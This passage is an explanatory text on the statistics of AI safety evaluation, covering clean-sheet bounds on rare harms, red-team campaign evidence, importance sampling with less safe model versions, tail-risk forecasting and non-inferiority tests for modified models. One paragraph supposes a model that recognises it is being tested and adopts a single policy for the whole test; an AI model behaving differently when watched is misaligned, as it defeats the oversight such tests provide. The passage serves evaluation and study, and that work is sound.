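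Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of argument to self-driving cars in 2016. Driving in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet does better takes about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance, and the developer would have to keep the software unchanged throughout.

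### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur's paper on red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, approaches the limit through Bayes' rule. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, a higher rate p and a lower rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. A clean result on n trials multiplies the odds that the system has the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

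which is close to e^(−np(1 − r)) when p is small. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the owner's 3,000 clean conversations multiply the odds by 0.22. If the rates are one in a million and one in two million, the same result multiplies them by 0.9985, so the owner has learned almost nothing.

Turning the formula round gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can be informative. Suppose the tester can afford N trials and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by tau or less. The higher rate must then be at least about

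−ln(tau) / (N(1 − r))

Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an example of the largest feasible benchmark. With r at one half, a clean result on that many trials can halve the odds only if the higher rate is at least about 1 in 72,000. An owner who starts from even odds and considers a bad release 100 times as harmful as a needless delay needs a clean result to cut the odds to one hundredth. For 100,000 trials to do this, the higher rate must be at least about 1 in 11,000. Testing for a one-in-a-million harm to the same standard would take 9.2 million trials.

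The true rates of particular harms, such as help with biological weapons, are largely unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that any of them is below this limit. The rate also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter rule that counts borderline cases may raise it enough for a test of ordinary size to measure.

The owner could apply this by counting every conversation in which the agent opens a stranger's account, whether or not it then pays out money. It takes 29,956 conversations without this mistake to show that it happens less than once in 10,000. The owner would also need 299 staged mistakes without a payment to show that fewer than 1 in 100 lead to one. Together, the two tests imply that wrongful payments occur in fewer than one in a million conversations. They take about 30,000 trials instead of three million, but the chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong could be as high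 as 10%. The result also depends on the staged mistakes being as likely to end in a payment as the agent's real ones.

### When one harm outweighs a clean sheet

Finding exactly one harm in n trials multiplies the odds by 1/r and by the factor for n − 1 clean trials. The next table compares this result with a clean one for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. In the table, the lower rate is half the higher one.

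| Higher rate | Effect of a clean result on the odds of the higher rate | Effect of exactly one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divides them by 13.7 | divides them by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | divides them by 3.7 | divides them by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divides them by 1.3 | multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | divides them by 1.03 | multiplies them by 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | divides them by 1.003 | multiplies them by 1.99 |

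Observing no harms and observing exactly one carry equal weight as evidence when the higher rate is ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is about 1 in 750 for this test. Kaur concludes that observing no harms is the stronger evidence above that rate and observing one is the stronger below it. This is correct, but less favourable to benchmarks than it sounds. Once the higher rate exceeds about 1 in 375, observing exactly one harm is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher one would have produced more. Observing no harms therefore outweighs a harm that counts against the system only when the higher rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

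For rare harms, a single failure can at most double the odds in this comparison, because occasional failures can also happen at the lower rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that a single failure is much stronger evidence that the system can produce the harm at all. If a reproduced harmful reply would be a false alarm only 1 time in 100, it multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by 100.

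### Eight test suites

The eight test suites in Kaur's audit range from 250 to 2,100 items. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, a suite needs 299 items to keep the probability of a false pass below 5%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for that rate, but none is large enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000. AdvBench would find no harm 59.4% of the time at 1 in 1,000, and 94.9% of the time at 1 in 10,000. At the same 5% threshold, a clean AdvBench run only supports an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1 in 174.

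Detecting a difference between two models is harder still. If one model does harm in 1% of trials and another in 0.5%, the eight suites would have a 14.9% to 59.3% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur's calculations use assumed harm rates, and the only information they use about each suite is its size. One of the eight suites, XSTest, consists of harmless prompts and measures how often a model needlessly refuses them. Another, SafetyBench, contains multiple-choice questions. Adding more items of these kinds would not show how often a model does harm when people use it. The audit is therefore good evidence that the suites are too small to measure rare harms, but it is no evidence that larger versions would be adequate.

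### What the calculation assumes

Kaur's limits depend on which two rates the tester compares. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the owner's 3,000 clean conversations divide the odds by 15 when the alternative is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier comparison of good and bad versions, but by only 1.35 when the alternative is 9 in 10,000. Someone can therefore make a test look more impressive by choosing a very low alternative rate. The upper confidence bound doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't require a second rate.

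Independence is harder to achieve in larger tests. Nobody will write three million separate scripts, so suppose the team writes 10,000 and runs each 300 times. If the correlation between results from the same script is only 0.01, the design effect is 3.99 and the effective sample size falls from three million to about 750,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls to about 97,000.

Trials can also share a cause that no design effect captures. If a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole test, thousands of clean replies may reflect a single choice. Kaur argues that the replies together then provide no more information about the model's safety than that choice does.

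### A high success rate is not enough

The same formula applies to human or automated attackers. Let q1 be the probability that one attack campaign produces a harm if the system is unsafe, and q0 the probability if the system is acceptably safe. A campaign that produces no harm multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

If a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system (q1) and a 10% chance against a safe one (q0), one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts that provokes harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000 in an unsafe system, and half that in a safe one, would need about 4,400 clean trials for the same reduction. If q1 and q0 are both 90%, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged because it is equally unlikely for safe and unsafe systems. With q1 at 90% and q0 at 85%, five failed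 campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. An attack success rate reported on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much to infer from a failed attack. A procedure might succeed against nearly every system because its scoring rule counts trivial lapses.

To estimate q1, testers need a system known to be unsafe. The owner could have an engineer disable the check on account ownership in a copy of the agent and ask red-teamers to attack it without telling them about the change. If all ten campaigns against the copy succeed, the 95% lower bound on q1 is only 74%. With q1 at that bound and q0 at 10%, a failed campaign against the real agent would divide the odds by about 3.5. The result also applies only to faults about as easy to find as the planted one. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a system that the testers already know to be acceptable.

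An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one independent trial, not a hundred. A second trial would require starting again with a different attacker or random seed and no information from the first.

### Sampling harm more often than it occurs

Kaur's limit for benchmarks applies to trials in which harm occurs at its ordinary rate. *Importance sampling* avoids this limit by testing under conditions that make harm more common and giving each observed harm a smaller weight. If an outcome has probability P in use and probability Q in the test, each occurrence counts as P/Q. In the long run, the average of the weighted results equals the true rate if every harmful outcome possible in use can also occur in the test.

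Suppose that 1 real conversation in 10,000 contains a request to merge two accounts, and that the agent makes a wrong payment in 1% of these and never elsewhere. The harm rate is then one in a million, and 10,000 ordinary test conversations would have only a 1% chance of showing a wrong payment. The owner instead makes half of the 10,000 test conversations merge requests, which produce about 50 wrong payments. Each gets a weight of 1/5,000, because merge requests are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 conversations gives one in a million.

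The estimate can also be badly wrong even when its interval is narrow. Suppose the agent also makes a wrong payment in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, so the true rate is 11 in a million. The 5,000 ordinary conversations in the test would contain no such failure 95% of the time. The owner would still see about 50 failures and calculate a narrow interval around one in a million. The estimate is correct when averaged over many repetitions of the test, because the fault carries a large weight when it does appear, but the owner runs the test only once.

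### Borrowing replies from a less safe model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's replies to a fixed request. Its first experiment supports Broadwater's finding that models with similar scores on a few replies can differ under repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one reply per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9%.

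To estimate the probability of a harmful reply more cheaply, they made less safe versions of each model by altering its internal activity as it ran. The procedure has three steps:

1. Build a family of less safe versions, some blended with the original model so that their replies stay close to its own.
2. Use a small share of the requests to select the version whose replies best match the harmful replies of the original.
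3. Sample replies from that version, have a grader mark the harmful ones, and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version.

If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a harm.

Across five models, estimates from 1,000 replies per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 replies sampled directly. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts on small sets of leading questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

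These comparisons support the method only down to about 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples cannot check anything much rarer. The paper also gives far smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. An ordinary rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. Only the larger figure is easy to check by direct sampling. The effect of wording has some independent support. When the researchers sampled 100 replies per request from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful reply, compared with 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimated risk.

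The less safe version must also fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the less safe version gives it once in a million. A sample of 1,000 replies from the less safe version would miss it 99.9% of the time. This is a serious concern for the support agent, because making a model more willing to answer harmful requests won't necessarily make it more likely to confuse two customers' accounts. The method also requires access to the model's weights, inherits the grader's mistakes, and has been tried only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to whole conversations, but it needs a simulated user that replies like a real one.

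### Searching for the inputs that fail

Another way to make failures more common is to change the inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They wrote nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each producing about 100,000 problems, and tested three small models. They took a majority vote over several replies to each problem, which removes many random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently.

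The remaining errors were highly concentrated. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A search can exploit this pattern:

1. Draw problems with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Find the failures and raise the probability of the values that occur in them.
3. Draw again from the new distribution, and repeat for ten rounds.
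4. Mix the final distribution with the original one, so that 10% to 50% of draws still come from the original.
5. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

The fourth step protects against extreme weights. If 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, no failure can have a weight above 10.

For most combinations of model and template, direct sampling needed 1 to 17 times as many problems as the method to reach the same precision. The headline figure of 156 times comes from one model on one template, where failures were unusually concentrated. The savings usually grew with the number of replies in the vote, because a larger share of the errors that remained after voting were consistent. On one template, two models that both scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference an ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to detect.

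None of the estimates reached five nines (99.999% reliability). The lowest estimated failure rate was 1.7 in 10,000. Where a model never failed, Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million, which is the bound for a million trials without a failure at their confidence level. However, they resampled stored replies to about 100,000 problems, and redrawing the same replies adds no evidence. If each problem counts as one trial, the bound is about 5.3 in 100,000.

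The researchers' 99% intervals rely on a normal approximation, and they counted savings only for settings in which 98% to 100% of repeated intervals contained the true failure rate. They could check this because they had calculated that rate almost exactly from a billion resampled results. An owner who doesn't know the true rate can't make this check and could unknowingly choose a setting whose intervals are too narrow.

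The search also needs some failures to learn from. If the true rate is one in a million and each of the ten rounds draws 10,000 inputs, there is a 90% chance that no failure appears and the distribution never changes. The method can therefore estimate the rate of a known kind of failure more precisely, but it is unlikely to discover a kind that is far too rare for direct sampling to find. It also suits problems with fixed blanks and answers that a formula can check. The support agent's owner could vary the type of request, language and account status in a similar way, but the search would miss a fault that depends on anything outside those blanks.

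### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Reliable estimates for the tested queries don't measure the risk from untested ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a test of a few hundred queries to predict the risk of the worst query among many thousands. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look harmless in a single trial, but that probability still measures how close the model comes to failing.

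The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest. It fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extends the line to rarer queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. The straight line is correct for one of these, the Gumbel pattern.

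Suppose the top 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 15 for the worst of a million. Halving the second measurement to 1 in 20,000 would lower the forecast for a million queries to 1 in 38, a change by a factor of 2.5.

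In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the probability of a harmful response to whichever of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries was most likely to elicit one. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

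The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were no larger than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. A smaller experiment measured whether the replies contained useful instructions, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. The average error there was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts were right only 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

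Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates with their forecasts, and they assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test can miss rare but dangerous queries. If 1 query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, in which case the ten highest scores provide no information about that kind. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to billions would go well beyond the evidence.

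### Which results are guaranteed

None of these three methods, as published, gives a guaranteed upper bound on the harm rate. Angell and colleagues provide point estimates, and Kim and colleagues provide intervals that are approximately right when the sample includes enough of the important failures. Jones and colleagues provide a forecast that depends on the fitted line continuing beyond the data. All three can help find weaknesses and decide where to test further, but none can replace a release test with a stated alpha.

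The mixing step used by Kim and colleagues could support a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate. If half of the draws come from the original distribution, failures occur in the test at no less than half their true rate, whichever inputs cause them. If about six million independent draws then produced no failures, that would exclude a true rate of one in a million at 95% confidence. That is twice as many draws as direct testing needs, because the guarantee has to hold even if the search concentrated on the wrong inputs.

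A small test can give a guaranteed bound on a rare harm only if there is a reason to rule out most of the possible failures without sampling them. Suppose that the software makes the refund tool available only in conversations about merged accounts, and that these are 1 conversation in 10,000. Wrong payments can then occur only in those conversations. If the agent completes an independent, representative sample of 299 of these conversations without a wrong payment, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong payments is 1% in such conversations and one in a million across all conversations. The owner would have to verify the restriction by inspecting the software, and do so again whenever an engineer changes the code that enforces it.

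## Comparing a modified version with the version it replaces

When the engineer adds the refund tool, the owner may already know the old agent's harm rate well from tests and millions of real conversations. The more such changes alter safety, the less this knowledge applies to the new version. The purpose of a change is a poor guide to its effect on safety, because nobody can tell how the model will behave by examining new weights or a new tool.

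### Changes that looked harmless

The early evidence came from fine-tuning. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on general-purpose instructions with no harmful content, and both models then gave more harmful answers than before. Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect after training a Llama 2 model on school mathematics. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) summarise this work and test its repeatability in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained two small models on each of two harmless datasets of 14,624 examples, using five random seeds for each combination, and gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. Harmful replies became substantially more common in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through one dataset, a Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82%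 of the requests, depending on the seed.

Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage. The new content therefore seems to matter more than the training process itself. But the direction of the effect isn't always clear. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), training a Llama model on school mathematics brought its harm rate well below the original on one set of unsafe requests and above it on another.

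Compression has mixed effects too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether compressed models that still write well are also still safe, using 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, the quality score held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a small Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points. Language models did the grading, and the largest model tested had about 7 billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. The results are still a good reason to run safety tests on a compressed model even when its quality looks fine.

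*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found a change in the opposite direction. Kaya tested three small models and their compressed copies, in which each weight takes one of 16 values, on 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals). One Llama model complied with 45.0% of the prompts, and its compressed copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at recognising harm. A copy in another format of similar size showed no such change. Kaya concludes that each compressed copy needs its own comparison with the original.

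The closest evidence on how a new tool affects safety comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six leading models directly and inside three kinds of agent software, scoring 60,112 replies in all. Two kinds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On identical questions about *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third kind lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of this may be a measurement effect, because the software usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on.

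None of these experiments measured leaks of customer data. They give the owner a reason to test the new version, but no estimate of its harm rate.

### Four claims and their tests

Let p0 be the current version's harm rate, p1 the modified version's harm rate, and d = p1 − p0, so that a positive d means the modified version is worse. Let m be the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in harm rate that the owner accepts as harmless, and let T be the harm threshold. The owner can try to establish any of four claims, each by rejecting the hypothesis that it is false.

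| Claim about the modified version | Null hypothesis | Evidence needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the incumbent (superiority) | d ≥ 0 | 95% upper bound on d is below 0 |
| Not worse by m or more (non-inferiority) | d ≥ m | 95% upper bound on d is below m |
| Equivalent within m | d ≤ −m or d ≥ m | 95% upper bound on d is below m, and 95% lower bound is above −m |
| Below the threshold | p1 ≥ T | 95% upper bound on p1 is below T |

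A superiority test suits a change meant to fix a safety problem. If the agent has been leaking addresses and an engineer adds a check to prevent this, the owner should want evidence that leaks have become rarer. Requiring the same evidence for the refund tool, which was not added to improve privacy, would be unreasonable, because a version exactly as safe as the one it replaces would fail a superiority test 95% of the time.

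A non-inferiority test suits changes made for reasons other than safety, such as new features or lower running costs. The owner accepts that the agent may have become slightly worse and asks for evidence that it hasn't become much worse.

Equivalence also limits how far the harm rate may fall. A release decision rarely needs this limit, because a lower leak rate is no reason to block an agent. The limit matters when a difference in either direction would mislead, as it might if a team wanted to test a cheaper compressed copy and apply the results to the original. The 10-point drop in Kaya's experiment would rule this out, even though the copy looks safer. The standard method is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for d is between −m and m.

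The first three claims offer little reassurance if the incumbent is unsafe. If the incumbent leaks in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, a version that leaks in 2 is better but still at twice the threshold. The absolute test, however, can pass a version that is much less safe than the incumbent. If the incumbent leaks once in 10,000 conversations, a version that leaks five times as often is still below the threshold, but customers would suffer 500 disclosures a month instead of 100. For a change like the refund tool, the owner should therefore require both non-inferiority and a rate below the threshold.

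### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Teams often report instead that they found no significant difference between the two versions. Suppose the owner tries each version in 100 difficult conversations in which a caller asks for somebody else's details. The old agent discloses data in 4 conversations and the new one in 8. Fisher's exact test gives a 37% probability that chance alone would divide 12 disclosures at least this unevenly between two groups of equal size, so the difference is far from significant.

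The observed rate still doubled, but the result supports none of the four claims. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points better to 11 worse, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a near-quadrupling of the rate. If the true rates were 4% and 8%, a comparison of this size would fail to detect the difference about 86% of the time.

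In Kaya's data, the compressed copy of a third model, Qwen3-4B, complied with jailbreak prompts more often than the original, by 3.8 percentage points. The difference was not significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. But the 95% interval ran from 0.2 to 7.5 points worse, so the data cannot exclude a worsening larger than Kaya's equivalence margin of 5 points.

A statistically significant difference can also be small enough to accept, but judging that requires a margin. The 0.8-point losses that Gringras measured were significant because the sample was so large, yet the equivalence test showed that they were within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered in advance.

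For experiments on how much an AI system helps people do harm, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests in place of claims of no significant difference. They also recommend making these experiments large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The comparison of 100 conversations with 100 others had a 14% chance of detecting a doubling.

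### Using the same prompts for both versions

The owner can compare the two versions more precisely, with the same number of conversations, by giving both the same prompts. If each version gets a separate sample, one may get harder prompts by chance. Using the same prompts removes this source of difference, which is why Arawjo recommends paired comparisons for AI evaluations.

Suppose the owner puts 200 difficult prompts to both versions, with these results:

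| | New version discloses | New version does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old version discloses | 7 | 1 |
| Old version does not | 9 | 183 |

The disclosure rates are again 4% and 8%. The two versions behaved alike on 190 of the 200 prompts, so all the evidence of a difference comes from the 10 *discordant pairs*, the prompts on which only one version disclosed data. These split 9 to 1. If the versions were equally harmful, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 22/1,024, or 2.1%. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the same totals, 8 and 16, had come from two separate sets of 200 prompts, Fisher's test would have given 14%.

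The saving depends on how often the two versions fail on the same prompts. If b is the share of prompts on which only the new version does harm and c the share on which only the old one does, the variance of the estimated difference over n prompts is

(b + c − (b − c)²)/n

For separate samples of n prompts each, it is

(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1))/n

In Kaya's experiment, there were 54 of the 400 prompts that only the original Llama model complied with and 13 that only the copy complied with. The first formula gives 0.157/n and the second 0.474/n. Separate samples would have needed about 1,200 prompts per version for the same precision.

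Whole conversations are harder to pair than single replies because the customer's second message depends on the agent's first answer. The owner can start both versions with the same customer, account and request, then let the conversations diverge. The test remains valid if the pairs are independent, but the versions will both fail in the same pair less often, so pairing will do less to reduce the number of test conversations needed.

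A discordant pair doesn't prove that the modification changed the agent's behaviour on that prompt. Kaya also made milder compressed copies, which showed no significant change in overall compliance. In one setting, the grader still labelled 3% to 10% of their replies differently from the originals'. Discordant pairs are evidence of a change in the overall harm rate only when many more of them go in one direction than the other.

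Pairing can also reduce the work of grading. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, runs both versions on live traffic and asks people to label only a sample of the cases where their outputs differ, until there is enough evidence that the update is not worse by more than a chosen tolerance. On replayed data, the audits that needed labels used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled traffic regardless of whether the versions agreed. More than half of the harmless updates needed no labels, because the two versions disagreed less often than the tolerance allowed.

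This method works only if identical outputs always get identical scores, and Balachandran excludes open-ended text that a judge has to grade. Two versions of a support agent will rarely word a reply the same way, but the owner could still apply the method to the accounts that each version opens, which software can compare exactly. If the two versions open different accounts for fewer than 1 request in 10,000, the rate of wrongly opened accounts cannot have risen by more than that. The owner doesn't have to check which version was right.

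### A scorer that treats the versions differently

Testing both versions on the same prompts does not correct for a grader whose error rates differ between them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show that a better-than-chance grader with the same error rates for both versions can shrink the measured difference but cannot create one or reverse its sign. If the error rates change with the modification, the grader can create a difference where none exists or reverse the sign of a real one.

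Suppose both versions of the agent leak in 4% of difficult conversations, but the grader detects 80% of the old version's leaks and only 40% of the new version's. The measured leak rates will be 3.2% and 1.6%, so the modification will appear to have halved the leak rate.

Abbas and colleagues compared eight small models with their compressed 4-bit copies on the same 520 harmful requests. When they counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, the copies refused 4.7 points less often. After they calibrated the results against human labels, the estimated rise in harmful replies was only 2.6 points. In a test of whether models prefer true answers to invented ones, compression raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 points under one scoring method and lowered it by 13.6 points under another. Both changes were statistically significant. A comparison therefore needs a sample of human labels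 from each version.

### Choosing a margin for a rare harm

The margins of 2 and 5 percentage points in these studies suit behaviour that occurs in a large share of replies, but they would be far too wide for the support agent. At a million conversations a month, a margin of 2 points would allow up to 20,000 additional disclosures, twenty times the total the owner tolerates.

It is better to base the margin on how many additional harms the change is worth. Suppose the old agent makes 200 disclosures a month, and the owner would accept up to 100 more in return for automatic refunds. The margin is then 1 in 10,000. The worst version within that margin would make just under 300 disclosures a month, well below the limit of 1,000. The owner should leave some of the gap between 300 and 1,000 unused, because each later modification may add disclosures up to its own margin.

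A margin this small makes the comparison very expensive. For alpha at 5% and an 80% chance of passing a version exactly as safe as the incumbent, the number of prompts needed is about

n = 6.18 × V/m²

where V is the variance of the difference for a single prompt, the numerator in the two formulas above. At 2 disclosures in 10,000 conversations, separate samples would need about 247,000 conversations with each version. If the versions shared half their failures, pairing would reduce this to about 124,000. The absolute test needs only a few thousand conversations, because it has to tell 200 disclosures a month from 1,000, whereas the comparison has to tell 200 from 300.

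The comparison becomes practical when it is limited to prompts where harm is common. Suppose all the old agent's leaks occur in requests to merge two accounts, which make up 1 in 200 conversations, and it leaks in 4% of those requests. A margin of 1 in 10,000 across all conversations then equals 2 percentage points among merge requests. If the versions again share half their failures, a paired test of about 620 merge requests is enough.

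That shortcut assumes that the modification creates no leaks elsewhere, and a refund tool easily could. The owner can compare the versions on merge requests and also run the absolute test on a representative sample of all conversations. The absolute test would catch new leaks only if they took the total past the threshold, so the owner should also write prompts about refunds and compare the versions on them.

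### When the average improves and one category gets worse

Suppose the old agent's 200 monthly disclosures consist of 190 order numbers and 10 sets of bank details, and the new version discloses 120 order numbers and 40 sets of bank details. Total disclosures have fallen by a fifth, and a large enough test on the total would support a claim of superiority, but disclosures of bank details, the more damaging kind, have quadrupled.

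Such reversals happen in real models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how models responded to 320 harmful requests when their stored record of the conversation was compressed. At one level of compression, a Llama model's refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, but the model complied with 12% (about 25) of the requests it had refused without compression. Some of those changes may be noise, as Kaya's milder copies showed. The owner would have to check whether the changes cluster in one kind of request and recur when testers repeat the requests.

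A change can also affect a model's answers on subjects that nobody meant to alter. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes updates that adapt a model to medicine but also change about a tenth of its legal answers. Tests of average accuracy miss this if the new answers are right about as often as the old ones. Similarly, a test of the support agent's average disclosure rate could miss a change in who gets hurt.

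Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, define an acceptable update as one that stays within a margin on every measure and improves on at least one. The margin can differ between measures. They consider setting every margin to zero too strict in some situations, because a version would then have to be better on every measure.

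The owner could adopt the first half of this rule, with a much smaller margin for bank details than for order numbers. The second half would block useful features that leave privacy unchanged. Each extra category adds another test that can give a wrong result, so the owner should separate categories only when their harms differ enough to justify it. But by default, an improvement in one category shouldn't offset a failure in another, because better protection for some customers' order numbers doesn't help the people whose bank details leak.

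### What regulators ask of modified systems

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI-based medical device can agree on future modifications with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. The FDA's current guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a manufacturer with such a plan can update its software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers. The law firm Knobbe Martens says the plan states what modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The firm also quotes the FDA's reminder that guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

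These requirements make the manufacturer choose its method before it sees the results, which is good statistical practice. They do not set a margin, a significance level or a number of test cases. Feng and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which proposed approving changes in advance but gave no specific test designs.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lightens some duties for a model that counts as about as safe as another, or safer. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". An encyclopaedia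 entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that a provider can avoid independent external evaluation by showing, partly through comparable benchmark performance, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

In statistical terms, "similarly safe or safer" is a non-inferiority claim. Establishing it from comparable benchmark performance requires a stated margin and error rate, since two models are more likely to look comparable on a small benchmark than on a large one. The result can also depend on the choice of benchmark. The Llama model trained on school mathematics looked safer than its original on one set of requests and less safe on another. A provider could make the claim testable by naming the benchmarks, the margin for each and the significance level before running the comparison.

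## Running many tests on one version

Testing separately for leaked order numbers and leaked bank details gives the owner two results, and most releases involve many more. The team may test several categories of harm in several languages, try different wordings of the agent's prompt, use more than one grader, and retrain the model with different random seeds. It may check new customers, business customers and other subgroups separately. It may also repeat a test that went badly, or look at the results before deciding which conversations to leave out. Each of these adds a chance of a wrong result. Whether that endangers customers depends on how the results affect the decision.

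Suppose engineers build 20 candidate versions, and every one leaks in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires 2,995 clean conversations. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the probability that at least one passes is 64%. An owner who releases whichever candidate passes has a real alpha of 64%, even if the team ran every test correctly.

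AI developers often compare many options on a small test. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts using 30 test items. If all 40 combinations fail 10% of the time, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes all 30 items. Using the same items for every combination makes the results more alike and lowers that chance, but the best score will still tend to overstate how well that combination performs.

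The owner can protect against this by dividing alpha among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each must pass at the 0.25% level, which takes 5,989 clean conversations per candidate, or about 120,000 in all. The owner can usually run fewer conversations by screening the candidates first, then testing only the chosen one on new conversations. Screening each candidate on 1,000 conversations and running the standard test on the chosen one takes about 23,000. A poor choice in screening may waste the final test, but it can't raise alpha, because the final test uses none of the screening data.

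### Three ways to correct

Suppose the owner tests the agent in six languages, with 6,700 conversations in each, and will launch it in every language that passes. The p-value for a language is the probability that an agent exactly at the threshold would make as few disclosures as were seen in the test, or fewer.

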